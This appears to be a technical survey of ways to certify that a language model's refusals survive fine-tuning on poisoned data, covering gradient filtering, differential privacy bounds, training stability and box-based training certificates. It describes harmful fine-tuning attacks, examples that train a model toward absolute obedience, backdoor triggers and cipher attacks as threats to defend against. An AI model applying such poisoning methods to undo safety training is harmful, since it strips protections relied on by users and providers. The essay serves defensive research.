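*GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) filters the training data. It defines a safety score S for a harmful prompt as the model's raw score for "I" as the first token of its answer minus its raw score for "Sure". It then estimates from the gradients how much training on each example would lower S, and removes the examples that would lower it most. This method assumes that the first token shows whether the model will refuse, so it relies on the shallowness described above.

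When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, its compliance rate was 98% without a defence and 1% with the filter. The filter also caught examples that contain no openly harmful text but train the model to regard itself as absolutely obedient, cutting the rate from 75% to 1%. It did worse when 90% of the examples were harmful. The rate was still 95% after one round of filtering and 25% after a second.

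Hu and colleagues also prove a theorem that approximates the effect of leaving out one example. The approximation error grows with the number of training steps, and they don't state its numerical size. The theorem isn't a certificate, which has to cover k examples that an attacker chooses for their combined effect. The filter they implement also simplifies the theorem's formula. It uses the weights from before fine-tuning and a single test prompt, whereas the formula averages over the whole run and many prompts.

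The procedure also misses backdoors. The provider first fine-tunes on all the data, then tests the model and filters the data only if the model fails. A backdoored model passes the test, so the filter never runs. Hu and colleagues exclude backdoors from their claims, along with attacks that hide harmful text in a cipher, and they assume that the safety test is always right.

The hybrid defence in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* comes closer to supplying the term that ordinary safety training lacks. At each step of safety training, it computes the gradient g_h of a batch of harmful examples, takes a small trial step as an attacker might, and recomputes the gradient as g̃_h. It adds a multiple of g_h − g̃_h to the safety update, to steer the model towards weights where a harmful step makes little progress. It also shifts the model's internal activations by a fixed amount in the direction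 that most weakens safety, and trains the model to refuse anyway.

This does prepare the model for a later update, but only for one short simulated step on harmful examples that the provider chose. The hybrid and its two component defences each refused all ten harmful prompts before the attack. After one pass over 500 harmful examples, the hybrid refused two, the activation shift alone refused three, and the trial step alone refused five. A repeat of the hybrid run with the same settings refused four. The paper acknowledges that these differences are too small to rank the methods. The experiment also included no undefended model for comparison, so it can't show how much protection any of them added.

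Better experiments would remove those weaknesses but still not give a bound. Bakman and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation which found that attackers could get around several earlier defences by adapting to them. Some newer defences may hold up better. Zhang and colleagues tested seven existing defences on the database-query training that had left Llama 2 with a 15.4% compliance rate, and got rates between 0% and 14.6%. But that training data was harmless, so even the 0% result is little evidence of how a defence would perform against an attacker who knows it.

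Nobody could test every possible hostile example, even for k = 1. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, there are roughly 10²⁵⁵ possible texts of fifty tokens, and any of them could be the hostile one. A bound therefore has to rest on something that holds for all of them, such as a cap that the training code applies to every example's gradient.

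## What does differential privacy promise when some examples are hostile?

Capping each example's gradient limits how far one example can push a single training step, but the pushes can still add up over thousands of steps. Differential privacy combines the cap with random noise. If the noise is large compared with the capped push, training is about as likely to produce any given model with the example as without it. Computer scientists devised this property to protect people whose records are in a dataset, since a result that is about as likely without a person's record reveals little about that person. The same property limits what a hostile example can do, because an example that barely changes the probabilities can't turn a model that nearly always refuses into one that nearly always complies.

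### The definition and the training method

A training procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible trained models,

P(A(D′) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D) ∈ S) + δ.

The probabilities come from the randomness in training. S might be the set of all models that answer more than half of a list of harmful requests. If training on clean data produces such a model once in 1,000 runs and ε is 1, one hostile example can raise that rate to at most 2.7 in 1,000, plus δ. The δ term allows for rare outcomes where the limit on the ratio fails, and researchers usually set it to one in 100,000 or less.

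The inequality has to hold for every possible example, whatever it contains. Differential privacy therefore sets the same limit on an example's influence whether it is openly harmful or looks harmless, like the ones Wang, Hu and colleagues built.

The standard way to train a neural network under this constraint is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). Each training step has five parts:

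1. The provider draws a random batch, including each training example independently with probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, keeping its direction.
4. It sums these gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
5. It divides the result by a fixed number, multiplies it by the learning rate and moves the weights by that amount.

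The cap applies to each example's gradient, whereas ordinary clipping applies to the batch's average gradient. With C = 1, the stock refusal (gradient length 58.56) and the tailored answer (gradient length 7.34) would each contribute a gradient of length 1.

Suppose every example is in every batch (q = 1). One extra example shifts the sum by at most C, and the noise has a standard deviation of σC. To work out from one step which dataset the provider used, an observer has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres are at most 1/σ standard deviations apart. This guarantee is called Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, with μ = 1/σ. Each step adds evidence, so μ grows to √T/σ over T steps. With σ = 10, a hundred steps give μ = 1.

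Random batches help a great deal, because an example that is absent from a batch has no effect on that step. When σ/q is large, as *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) observes, a step with random batches behaves much like a full-batch step with noise of σ/q, so μ is roughly q√T/σ. For 2,000 steps with q = 1/100, μ = 0.1 would take a σ of about 4.5. (A certificate would need the exact calculation.)

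Differential privacy also deals with some of the complications in counting examples. The calculation already accounts for repeated passes over the data, through q and T. The learning rate doesn't affect the guarantee, because it multiplies the gradients and the noise alike. An example is whatever unit the provider clips, so if the provider clips the gradient of a whole conversation, each conversation counts as one example, whatever its length. But an attacker who submits the same text ten times has used ten examples.

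Adding noise gives no such guarantee unless something also limits how far the harmful examples can move the model's weights. *Panacea* (2025) reports that adding Gaussian noise to the weights after harmful fine-tuning made harmful answers less likely, and that more noise had a larger effect. But the fine-tuning had no such limit, so a stronger attack could outweigh any fixed amount of noise.

### From one hostile example to k

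To get from D to a dataset with k hostile examples, change one example at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of a bad outcome by at most e^ε and adds at most δ. After two changes the limit is e^(2ε)P + δ(1 + e^ε), where P is the probability under the clean run, and after k changes it is

e^(kε) · P + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This is group privacy. The protection weakens exponentially with k. At ε = 1, ten examples can multiply a probability by up to 22,026.

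Ma and colleagues applied this reasoning to poisoning. Their attacker wants to lower an average cost J, which can measure anything about the trained model. For pure ε-differential privacy (δ = 0), they proved that k changes to the training data can't push J below e^(−kε) times its clean value if the cost is never negative, or below e^(kε) times its clean value if the cost is never positive. A second theorem extends the bounds to δ > 0, which adds terms in δ and requires the cost to have a known range.

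The definition concerns probabilities of sets of models, while J is an average, and the proof has to connect the two. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve that gives, for each level a, the probability that the quantity exceeds a. The models above a given level form a set, so the privacy inequality holds at every level. Adding up the levels gives the same inequality for the average, and applying it k times gives the theorem. (Three lines of the printed proof for negative costs have e^(−ε) where e^ε belongs, but the theorem itself is correct.)

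Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners to see how much of the permitted damage they could do. Their targets were logistic and ridge regression, with noise added either to the training objective or to the finished model. The attack chose k training items and altered them by gradient descent. On an artificial dataset of 317 points with ε = 0.1, one attack tried to move the learned model towards a chosen target. Half the squared distance to that target averaged 3.43 after the attacker altered 10 points and 1.20 when the attacker could alter all 317. On records of 310 orthopaedic patients, also at ε = 0.1, the attack pushed a small cluster of abnormal cases towards a "normal" label. On 1,598 wine samples at ε = 1, altering 100 samples raised the predicted quality of a bad wine.

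In all of these experiments the attacks did less damage than the theorem allows. At ε = 0.1, the theorem allows a non-negative cost to fall to 13.5% of its clean value after 20 changes and to 0.005% after 100, so with 100 changes it hardly restricts the attacker. Ma and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because the theorem uses only the privacy property and not the details of the particular learner, or because their attacks weren't strong enough. If the first reason is right, a model trained with DP-SGD may withstand more hostile examples than its certificate covers, but the provider can't rely on that.

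### A bound on the compliance rate

To turn the theorem into a statement about refusal, set the cost to minus the compliance rate, so that the attacker lowers the cost by raising compliance. Write p for the clean run's expected compliance rate. Then, for every dataset D′ with at most k hostile changes,

E[c(A(D′))] ≤ e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

If the clean-run rate is 0.1% and we ignore δ, then with ε = 1, one hostile example can raise the expected rate to at most 0.27%, three to at most 2.0%, and six to at most 40.3%. With seven, the bound is 110%, which rules out nothing. With ε = 0.1, the bound is 49.3% for 62 hostile examples and passes 50% at 63. With ε = 8, a value considered acceptable in many private-training papers, the bound is 298% for a single hostile example, so it rules out nothing.

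The δ term is usually small. At δ = 10⁻⁶, it adds 0.02 percentage points for six examples at ε = 1, and about half a point for 62 examples at ε = 0.1. At δ = 10⁻⁵, it adds 4.7 points in the 62-example case, which reduces the number of examples covered from 62 to 61.

A 50% limit on the expected rate is generous. Lowering it to 5% reduces the radius from 6 to 3 at ε = 1 and from 62 to 39 at ε = 0.1. Certifying that ten hostile examples can't raise the rate from 2% in a clean run to above 5% requires an ε of at most 0.092.

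The limit on compliance depends heavily on whether it is calculated from the compliance rate or the refusal rate. Ma and colleagues' theorem for non-negative costs also applies to the refusal rate, and guarantees that at least e^(−kε) of it remains after k hostile examples. With a clean refusal rate of 99.9% and ε = 1, this allows one example to cut refusals to 36.8% and so raise compliance to 63.2%, whereas the first bound allowed only 0.27%. Both bounds hold for the same training run, but dividing 99.9% by 2.7 changes it by far more percentage points than multiplying 0.1% by 2.7. At ε = 0.1, the refusal version stops excluding 50% compliance at k = 7 instead of k = 63. The refusal version gives the lower limit on compliance only once the first bound has passed 99.9%, when neither is useful.

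A clean-run rate of 0.1% is also optimistic. The next table gives the largest k at which the bound stays below 50%, for that rate and for three rates that Zhang, He and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 8B. They measured those three under ordinary training, and DP-SGD might well give different rates.

| Clean-run compliance rate | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | μ = 1 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (the example above) | 6 | 62 | 3 | 30 |
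| 1.5% (before any fine-tuning) | 3 | 35 | 2 | 21 |
| 7.6% (after maths problems) | 1 | 18 | 1 | 14 |
| 30.9% (after dialogue summaries) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The last two columns use μ-GDP, which fits DP-SGD's noise better. Van Dijk, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing DP-SGD with Shuffling and Batch Clipping*, restate the group rule for it: if training satisfies μ-GDP for one example, it satisfies kμ-GDP for k. The bound on expected compliance is then

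Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + kμ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

The formula treats trained models as if they were spread along a line in a bell curve, with those beyond some point complying. If 0.1% of clean runs comply, that point is 3.09 standard deviations from the centre. Each hostile example can move the centre at most μ standard deviations towards that point. With μ = 1, three examples can raise the compliance rate to 46.4%, and a fourth can raise it to 81.8%. With μ = 0.1, it takes 31 examples to reach 50%. Real models needn't behave like this, but it is the worst case that μ-GDP allows.

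The columns for ε = 1 and μ = 1 correspond to different amounts of noise. Training that satisfies 1-GDP also satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the provider put only that pair into the first formula, it would get a bound of 8.0% for one hostile example and a vacuous bound for two. For the same training, the Gaussian formula gives 1.8% for one, 13.8% for two and 46.4% for three.

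*RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned several safety-trained models on just 10 harmful examples, using ordinary adapter training. Attacks then succeeded more than 70% of the time on Gemma 2 2B in each of three tests, and between 72% and 79% of the time on Qwen2.5 7B. To rule out 50% compliance after ten hostile examples, with a clean-run rate of 0.1%, a provider would need an ε of at most 0.62 or a μ of at most 0.31. To rule out 5% compliance, it would need an ε of at most 0.39 or a μ of at most 0.14. Each of these limits would have to be ten times smaller to cover the 100 hostile examples that raised Llama's rate above 90%. An ε that small requires a lot of noise, which reduces performance.

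### Getting more out of the same noise

The 1-GDP example shows how much the privacy accounting can weaken a bound. An (ε, δ) pair is one point on a curve, since every smaller ε holds with some larger δ. Privacy researchers choose a tiny δ because it can stand for the chance of exposing someone's record completely. A refusal bound doesn't need such a small δ, because a δ of 0.005 adds only half a percentage point for one hostile example. For 1-GDP training, the pair ε = 2.6 and δ = 0.005 gives the same 1.8% bound as the Gaussian formula. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* computes this curve numerically for DP-SGD and uses the most favourable point on it.

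The guarantee weakens further when it is extended from one example to k. A textbook rule converts an (ε, δ) guarantee for one example into a (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) guarantee for k examples, whatever the training method. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, considered 2,000 steps with q = 1/100, σ = 1 and a target δ of 10⁻⁶. Under the textbook rule, Google's TensorFlow Privacy library reported an infinite ε for groups of nine or more, because the single-example δ it needed was too small for the software to handle.

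Ganesh's method treats the k examples together from the start. The number of them in each step's batch is random. With k = 10 and q = 1/100, about 90.4% of batches contain none of the ten, 9.1% contain one and 0.4% contain more. If m are present, they shift the sum by at most mC. In the worst case, the noisy sum in a step with hostile examples therefore follows a mixture of bell curves centred at 0, C, 2C and so on. The method compares that mixture with the single bell curve of the clean run, then combines the comparison over all T steps. For fixed k, q, σ and T, a computer can do this almost exactly.

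In Ganesh's tests, ε then grew almost in proportion to k, even at ε values of about 50, whereas under the textbook rule it grew exponentially. This solves the problem with δ, but the main problem, the factor e^(kε) in the bound, remains because at a given δ the true ε for k examples is at least k times the ε for one.

The calculation is exact for an observer who sees the weights after every step. The compliance rate depends only on the final weights, so the real limit could be lower. Ganesh conjectures that for general neural networks the gain from hiding the earlier steps is marginal and may be zero.

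Van Dijk and colleagues give a bound in which μ grows with √k instead of k, so a hundred hostile examples would count like ten, but they state at the start of their paper that the result does not improve on existing work. The bound requires the provider to clip the combined gradient of a whole batch, so that several hostile examples in that batch can shift the result no further than one could. The provider must also shuffle the data so that each example appears once per pass, which limits k examples to affecting at most k batches per pass. The proof assumes a stronger adversary than usual and so loses much of the benefit of random batches, which makes μ much larger to begin with.

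### Adding examples and altering them

Ganesh's guarantee covers datasets that differ by up to k added examples, or by up to k removed ones. If changes are counted one example at a time in this way, altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so an ε of 0.1 that covers 62 added examples covers only 31 altered ones. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) count an alteration as one change, as Ma and colleagues do, but they assume the attacker cannot insert or delete examples.

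The contributor in the refusal setting mostly adds examples, which is the easier case to certify. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* handles mixtures of additions and removals by checking each possible split of the k changes separately and keeping the worst result. This gives a better certificate than one calculation for all splits together, but it requires k + 1 calculations.

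How the provider draws batches makes a similar difference. If every batch has exactly B examples, a hostile example replaces an ordinary one, and the sum can shift by 2C instead of C. In Ganesh's tests, fixed-size batches needed twice as much noise as batches of random size for nearly the same ε.

### Errors in the accounting

A certificate of this kind depends on a long calculation, and researchers have found mistakes in published calculations. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* reports an error in a 2023 analysis by Liu and colleagues, which extended Ma and colleagues' results to predictions on single inputs. The 2023 analysis didn't account for the fact that k hostile examples in a batch can shift the sum by kC.

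The other error concerns the division in part 5 of the training step. The original version of DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size, N·q, where N is the number of training examples. A later variant divides by the actual batch size. The usual privacy proofs leave out the division, although both divisors depend on the dataset. Lebeda and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that this can break the stated guarantee of the original version. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, then analysed both versions formally and tested them.

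Adding one example changes N to N + 1, so the noise in every coordinate shrinks slightly. The change is too small to detect in one coordinate, but a model has millions of them, each with a fresh sample of the noise, so an observer can estimate the noise level precisely enough to work out which dataset the provider used. As the number of weights grows, the guarantee for the original version disappears. Wang, Cui and colleagues audited four published methods using single training steps on datasets of four and five images, and all four leaked more than their stated guarantees allowed. For a standard dataset of 60,000 images, their theory still gives noticeably weaker guarantees for the methods that divide by the expected batch size.

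Language models have far more weights than the models in that audit. By a standard approximation, the change in noise level alone contributes a μ of about √(2n)/N per step, where n is the number of trained weights and N is the number of examples. For 8 billion weights and 7,500 examples, this is about 17, which makes the refusal bound vacuous for even one added example. The proof fails even though the noise changes by only about 0.013%, which is very unlikely to make a model stop refusing.

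The provider can easily fix this by dividing by a number chosen before it sees the data. The division then treats both datasets alike, and the original guarantee holds. Dividing by the expected batch size is also safe if the attacker only alters examples, because N stays the same. Opacus, Meta's library for private training, has used several divisors. Its 1.5 releases round the expected batch size down to a whole number, so most pairs of neighbouring datasets share a divisor, but the guarantee is weaker for pairs where the extra example changes the rounded value.

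The code can also differ from the proof in how it draws batches. Wang, Cui and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chua and colleagues, which found that some implementations shuffle the data but report the guarantee for independent random batches. A provider that wants to certify refusal has to check that the code it runs matches the algorithm in the proof.

### What the bound takes for granted

The bounds above are relative to the clean run, which may itself make the model refuse less often. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured this effect in the setting where a provider fine-tunes a safety-trained model on a customer's harmless data. In 84 of 138 fine-tuned models, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. If the compliance rate p after the clean run is 11%, then at ε = 1 the bound stays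 below 50% with one hostile example but exceeds it with two. Clipping and noise may change p in either direction, so the provider must measure p under DP-SGD instead of using the rate from ordinary training.

The provider can't measure p directly either, because its dataset may already contain the hostile examples. This hardly matters for requests on its test list, since it can test the trained model on them. For requests with a secret trigger, the provider has to argue that a model trained on clean data would refuse them. This is plausible if the trigger is a meaningless string, but some strings get safety-trained models to comply without any poisoning. For those strings, p is high and the bound gives no protection.

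Small values of p are also hard to establish. If a model refuses all 330 requests on a test list, the 95% upper limit on its compliance rate is about 0.9%. At ε = 1, this reduces the radius for a limit of 50% from 6 to 4. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests, all refused.

Because the group inequality applies to any set of models, differential privacy limits how often training produces a bad model as well as the average over runs. If at most 1% of clean runs produce a model that answers most harmful requests, then at ε = 0.1 ten hostile examples can raise that share to at most 2.7%, plus the δ term. But the provider would need about 300 clean runs, none of which produces such a model, to show with 95% confidence that the share is below 1%.

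A provider could also train many models on the same data, with fresh noise each time, and refuse a request whenever most of them refuse it. If the bound for that request is below 50%, hostile examples can't reverse the majority, although estimating the majority from a limited number of models introduces some error. Certified defences for image classifiers work this way. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* lists the need to train many models among its limitations, even though its tests used only small image datasets.

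The guarantee also covers only the steps that the accounting includes. If the provider tries ten learning rates on the contributed data and keeps the best model, the final ε has to account for all ten runs, because each one used the hostile examples. If a customer supplies the whole dataset, the bound is vacuous at any ε large enough for the model to learn much.

No published work appears to have applied such a bound to refusal in a language model. Rose and Oprea's overview of poisoning certificates from differential privacy lists four papers, from Ma and colleagues in 2019 to work from 2026 on DP-SGD, and none concerns refusals. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses differential privacy to keep the training data private while aligning a model with human preferences, but it doesn't bound what later fine-tuning can do. Ghitu and Wicker certify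 generated text against poisoning, but they do so by splitting the data and taking a vote.

The missing step is mostly measurement. A provider would have to fine-tune a safety-trained model using DP-SGD with an ε of around 0.1 or below, a fixed divisor and exact accounting for k examples, and report how often the model from the clean run complies with harmful requests. The formulas above would then give a radius.

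## Can limits on how far training moves the weights give a bound?

A provider can also try to limit the effect of hostile examples without adding noise. It would have to prove that k examples can shift the finished model's weights only a short distance, and that no shift that short undoes the model's refusals. Theorists had worked on the first part long before chatbots existed, mostly to explain why trained models also do well on new data. The second part is harder to prove for language models.

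### Stability of a training procedure

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, asked how much a learned function changes when someone removes one training example. In their strictest definition, a procedure A has uniform stability s if, for every dataset S, every example i in S and every test example z,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S without i), z)| ≤ s,

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on z. They call a procedure stable if s falls in proportion to 1/n as the number of training examples n grows. Replacing an example amounts to a removal and an addition, so it changes the loss by at most 2s.

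The definition covers every possible dataset, including those with hostile examples. As with group privacy, we can replace k examples one at a time, and here the total change is at most 2ks. This limit grows linearly with k rather than exponentially, so a procedure with a small enough s could tolerate many more hostile examples.

### Following two runs side by side

*Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) studies the stability of stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary training method that DP-SGD modifies. It examines how far apart the weights of two training runs can get when the runs start from the same weights and process their data in the same order, but their datasets differ in one example.

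When the runs reach the example that differs, their gradients may point in opposite directions. If no gradient is longer than L, a step with learning rate η then adds at most 2ηL to the gap between their weights. At all the other steps, both runs process the same example from slightly different weights, so the gap can shrink or grow depending on the shape of the loss.

Suppose first that the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, and that its gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance (β is the smoothness constant). Hardt and colleagues prove that if the learning rate is never above 2/β, a step on a shared example can't widen the gap. Only the differing example widens it, and the expected gap at the end is at most

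(2L/n) × (the sum of all the step sizes).

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and no gradient is longer than 1. Three passes, one example at a time at a learning rate of 0.0001, take 30,000 steps, and the step sizes sum to 3. Replacing one example can then change the final weights by at most 0.0006, and replacing ten can change them by at most 0.006. These limits hold for every run, not only on average, because each example is used exactly three times. Without the convexity argument, we would know only that each run ends within 3 of the starting point, so the runs with and without the replacements end at most 6 apart.

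The loss of a neural network isn't convex, as the two-weight model f(x) = w₂w₁x shows. With input 1 and target 0, its loss is ½(w₁w₂)². When both weights are 1, the loss has curvature 3 in the direction where the weights grow together, and curvature −1 in the direction where one grows while the other shrinks. Gradient steps push apart two training runs that differ along this second direction.

In the worst case, each shared step multiplies the gap by 1 + ηβ. Over a whole run, these factors multiply to about e^(β × the sum of the step sizes). With β = 10 and step sizes summing to 3, that is e³⁰, or about ten trillion. Adding up the contributions of ten hostile examples limits the gap to about two billion, so the only useful limit is the trivial cap of 6.

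The next table gives the limit on the gap when ten of the 10,000 examples are replaced, for that run and for one with a tenth of the learning rate.

| Loss | Steps sum to 3 | Steps sum to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| Non-convex, β = 1 | 0.038 | 0.0007 |
| Non-convex, β = 3 | 5.4 | 0.001 |
| Non-convex, β = 10 | 6 (trivial cap) | 0.0038 |
| Non-convex, β = 100 | 6 (trivial cap) | 0.6 (trivial cap) |

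A lower learning rate can restore the bound only if β is modest, and I know of no proven value of β for a full-size language model. β also can't be inferred from a model's outputs. For example, the two-weight model with weights 10 and 0.1 gives the same outputs as the one with weights 1 and 1, but the curvature of its loss is about 100 instead of 3.

Hardt and colleagues' theorem for non-convex losses requires the step size to shrink at least as fast as c/t, where t is the step number and c is a constant. When the examples come in random order, the runs usually take many steps before they meet the differing example, and by then the steps are too small for the gap to grow much. Suppose the step sizes shrink this way and sum to 3 over 30,000 steps, with L = 1 and β = 10. Replacing one example can then change a loss that runs from 0 to 1 by up to 0.22. For five replaced examples the bound exceeds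 1, so it is vacuous. The first step would also have to be more than 2,000 times larger than the 0.0001 used above, which hardly resembles ordinary fine-tuning.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, counteracts the growth. Hardt and colleagues show that decay at rate μ changes β to β − μ in their bounds. A provider could instead pull the weights towards the safety-trained model rather than towards zero. With β = 10 and μ = 20, ten replaced examples could then separate the runs by at most about 0.0002 on average, however long training lasted. But with gradients capped at 1, the pull would also keep the whole run within 0.05 of its starting point, so the customer's own data could hardly change the model.

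All of this concerns plain gradient descent. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) covers momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Developers commonly train language models with optimisers that also rescale the step for each weight, so a cap on the gradients does not directly cap the steps.

### From weights to refusals

A proven gap of 0.006 between weights doesn't bound the change in refusal unless someone also shows how much a shift of 0.006 can change the model's answers. Hardt and colleagues turn a bound on the weights into a bound on the loss by using L a second time. If the gradient of the loss never exceeds L, the loss can't change by more than L per unit of distance between the weights. They note that gradient clipping supplies a value for L, but that value limits only the length of the training steps. Clipping doesn't make the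 loss itself less steep, so it doesn't supply the L needed to bound the change in loss.

A bound on the average loss would not guarantee that the model keeps refusing harmful requests either. If a provider fine-tunes on maths problems, the average loss over maths problems may include no harmful requests. Even if one test request in a thousand were harmful, the model could stop refusing all of them while its average right-or-wrong score changed by only 0.001. Uniform stability is stronger because it holds for each test example separately, including any harmful request paired with a refusal.

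But the loss measures how probable one particular text is, while refusal is a yes-or-no decision. Bousquet and Elisseeff ran into this problem with classifiers. If the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, uniform stability can only be 0 or 1, and it is 0 only if the procedure always returns the same function. They look instead at the score behind the decision. If the threshold is 0 and the score is 3, the margin is 3, so replacing a training example can't flip the decision if it shifts the score by at most 0.1.

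For refusal, suppose the model always picks the token with the highest score. After the clean run, the score for "I" as the first token exceeds the score for "Sure" by m, and this difference changes by at most K per unit of distance in the weights. Changing the first token from "I" to "Sure" therefore requires moving the weights by at least m/K. With m = 3 and a gap of 0.006, the first token is safe if K is below 500. K must bound the change in every direction, everywhere within 0.006 of the clean weights, and the later tokens of the refusal need the same check.

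Experiments can give an upper bound on how far the weights can safely move, but not a lower bound. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a system for auditing fine-tuning, measured how much the weights had to change for backdoor and targeted attacks to succeed. The changes were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors from repeating the same computation. This difference helps an auditor tell tampering from rounding, but a cleverer attack might need a smaller change. Ponkshe and colleagues found no linear directions in weight space that were specific to safety. If refusal did depend on a few known directions, a bound would only need to limit movement along those.

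The provider can complete both halves of the proof if it trains only the model's last layer. This layer multiplies a vector of activations by a matrix W to score each possible next token. The standard training loss is convex in W if everything else is frozen and the input layer doesn't share W's weights, as it does in some models. If the activation vector is never longer than 1, no gradient is longer than √2, and the difference between two tokens' scores changes by at most √2 times the distance that W moves.

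For the run above, ten replaced examples can then shift W by at most 0.0085 and any score difference by at most 0.012. If every token of a refusal outscores the next-best token by more than 0.012 after the clean run, the model will give the same refusal word for word after the attack. Real activation vectors may be much longer than 1. At length 100 the limit is 120, and the provider would have to cut the learning rate by a factor of 10,000 to bring it back to 0.012. The clean data could still shift score differences by up to 6, the same as with activations of length 1.

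I think this is the most promising use of stability theory for refusals, because it needs neither noise nor an unknown constant, but the last layer alone can probably learn much less than the full model. Small adapters don't offer the same guarantee, because the usual kind multiplies two trained matrices, which makes the loss non-convex for the same reason as in the two-weight model.

### Enclosing every reachable model

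The formulas above assume the worst about the loss at every step. A computer can instead follow one particular training run and keep track of everything an attacker could have changed. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, call their method for this Abstract Gradient Training. It stores a lower and an upper limit for every weight, which together form a box in weight space. The box starts as a single point, the initial weights. At each step, the method does the following:

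1. It calculates limits on each example's gradient that hold for every set of weights in the box.
2. It works out the smallest and largest average gradient that the batch could have if the attacker had replaced up to k of its examples.
3. It moves the two ends of each weight's range accordingly.

Arbitrary replacements again require clipping, which here limits each weight's gradient separately. Suppose a batch of four examples has gradients of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 for some weight, the clipping limit is 1, and the attacker may replace one example. The average gradient is largest if the attacker replaces the −0.1 with 1, which gives 0.4, and smallest if the attacker replaces the 0.3 with −1, which gives −0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight that starts at 0 ends the step between −0.04 and 0.02. Without the attack, it ends at −0.0125. From the second step on, each gradient is also a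 range, because the weights it depends on are uncertain.

The final box contains every model the attacker could have produced. To certify a classifier's answer on an input, the method calculates the range of each class's score over the box. If the lowest possible score for one class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no choice of k replacements can change the answer.

The certificate covers one training run with a fixed starting point, data order and settings, so it applies to the specific model the provider ships, unlike a bound on an average over runs. Because the data order is fixed, each hostile example must replace an ordinary one. The proof would not apply if an added example pushed later ones into different batches.

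*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) uses the same boxes for unlearning and privacy. In unlearning, a company has to delete someone's data from a model. If every model in the box for up to k removals gives the same prediction, the company can keep serving that prediction as long as it has received fewer than k deletion requests. For privacy, a service can make its answers differentially private by adding noise to each prediction, and it needs less noise for predictions that a change in the data can't easily alter. With ε = 2, a yes-or-no prediction that is stable under 15 replacements has a sensitivity of at most 0.007, compared with 1 in the general worst case.

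### What the method has certified

The 2024 and 2025 papers apply the method to small models:

- **Household electricity use.** A network with one hidden layer of 50 units predicted power consumption. The limit on its error stayed informative even when the attacker could alter all 10,000 examples, as long as each alteration was small.
- **Handwritten digits (MNIST).** The attacker could change only labels. Deep Partition Aggregation, Levine and Feizi's voting method, gave stronger guarantees in every setting, but it took 3,000 models and about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds.
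- **Retinal scans (OCTMNIST).** After pre-training a small image network on three of four classes, the researchers fine-tuned its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from the fourth class. About 600 wrong labels per batch brought the guaranteed accuracy down to that of the model before fine-tuning.
- **Steering angles.** They fine-tuned the last few layers of a driving network on video with difficult lighting, and bounded the effect of slightly wrong labels.
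- **Film reviews.** A network judged whether reviews were positive, using numerical summaries of the text from the language model GPT-2 as its input. This experiment tested private prediction.

The retinal-scan experiment most closely resembles a provider fine-tuning a safety-trained model, and the film-review experiment is the closest the method has come to language, but neither model generated text.

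The box method doesn't extend to larger models because the boxes grow too wide. Running time isn't the obstacle, since the method usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. Sosnin and colleagues found in 2024 that the guarantees weaken as a network gets deeper or wider and as the learning rate rises, and they note that limits of this kind tend to loosen exponentially with depth. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks of several layers each. Classification among several classes also gives looser limits than a yes-or-no choice, and a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000.

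A box is also a loose bound when a model has billions of weights. If a proof guarantees only that the weights have moved a total distance of at most 0.006, any single weight may have moved by 0.006, so the box has to allow that much movement in every weight at once. With 8 billion weights, the corners of the box are 537 away from its centre. The certificate has to cover the models at those corners even though no attacker could reach them.

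The method also assumes that the attacker may have replaced k examples in every batch, so meaningful guarantees usually require large batches and few passes over the data. Ten hostile examples are 0.2% of a batch of 6,000 but 8% of a batch of 128.

Tighter shapes exist but take far longer to compute. In one test, Sosnin and colleagues trained a classifier with ten weights on 128 points and let the attacker flip one label. The box method took about two seconds and gave ranges for the ten weights with a total width of 340. Describing the entire training run as a single optimisation problem and solving it exactly cut the total width to 15 but took 54 minutes.

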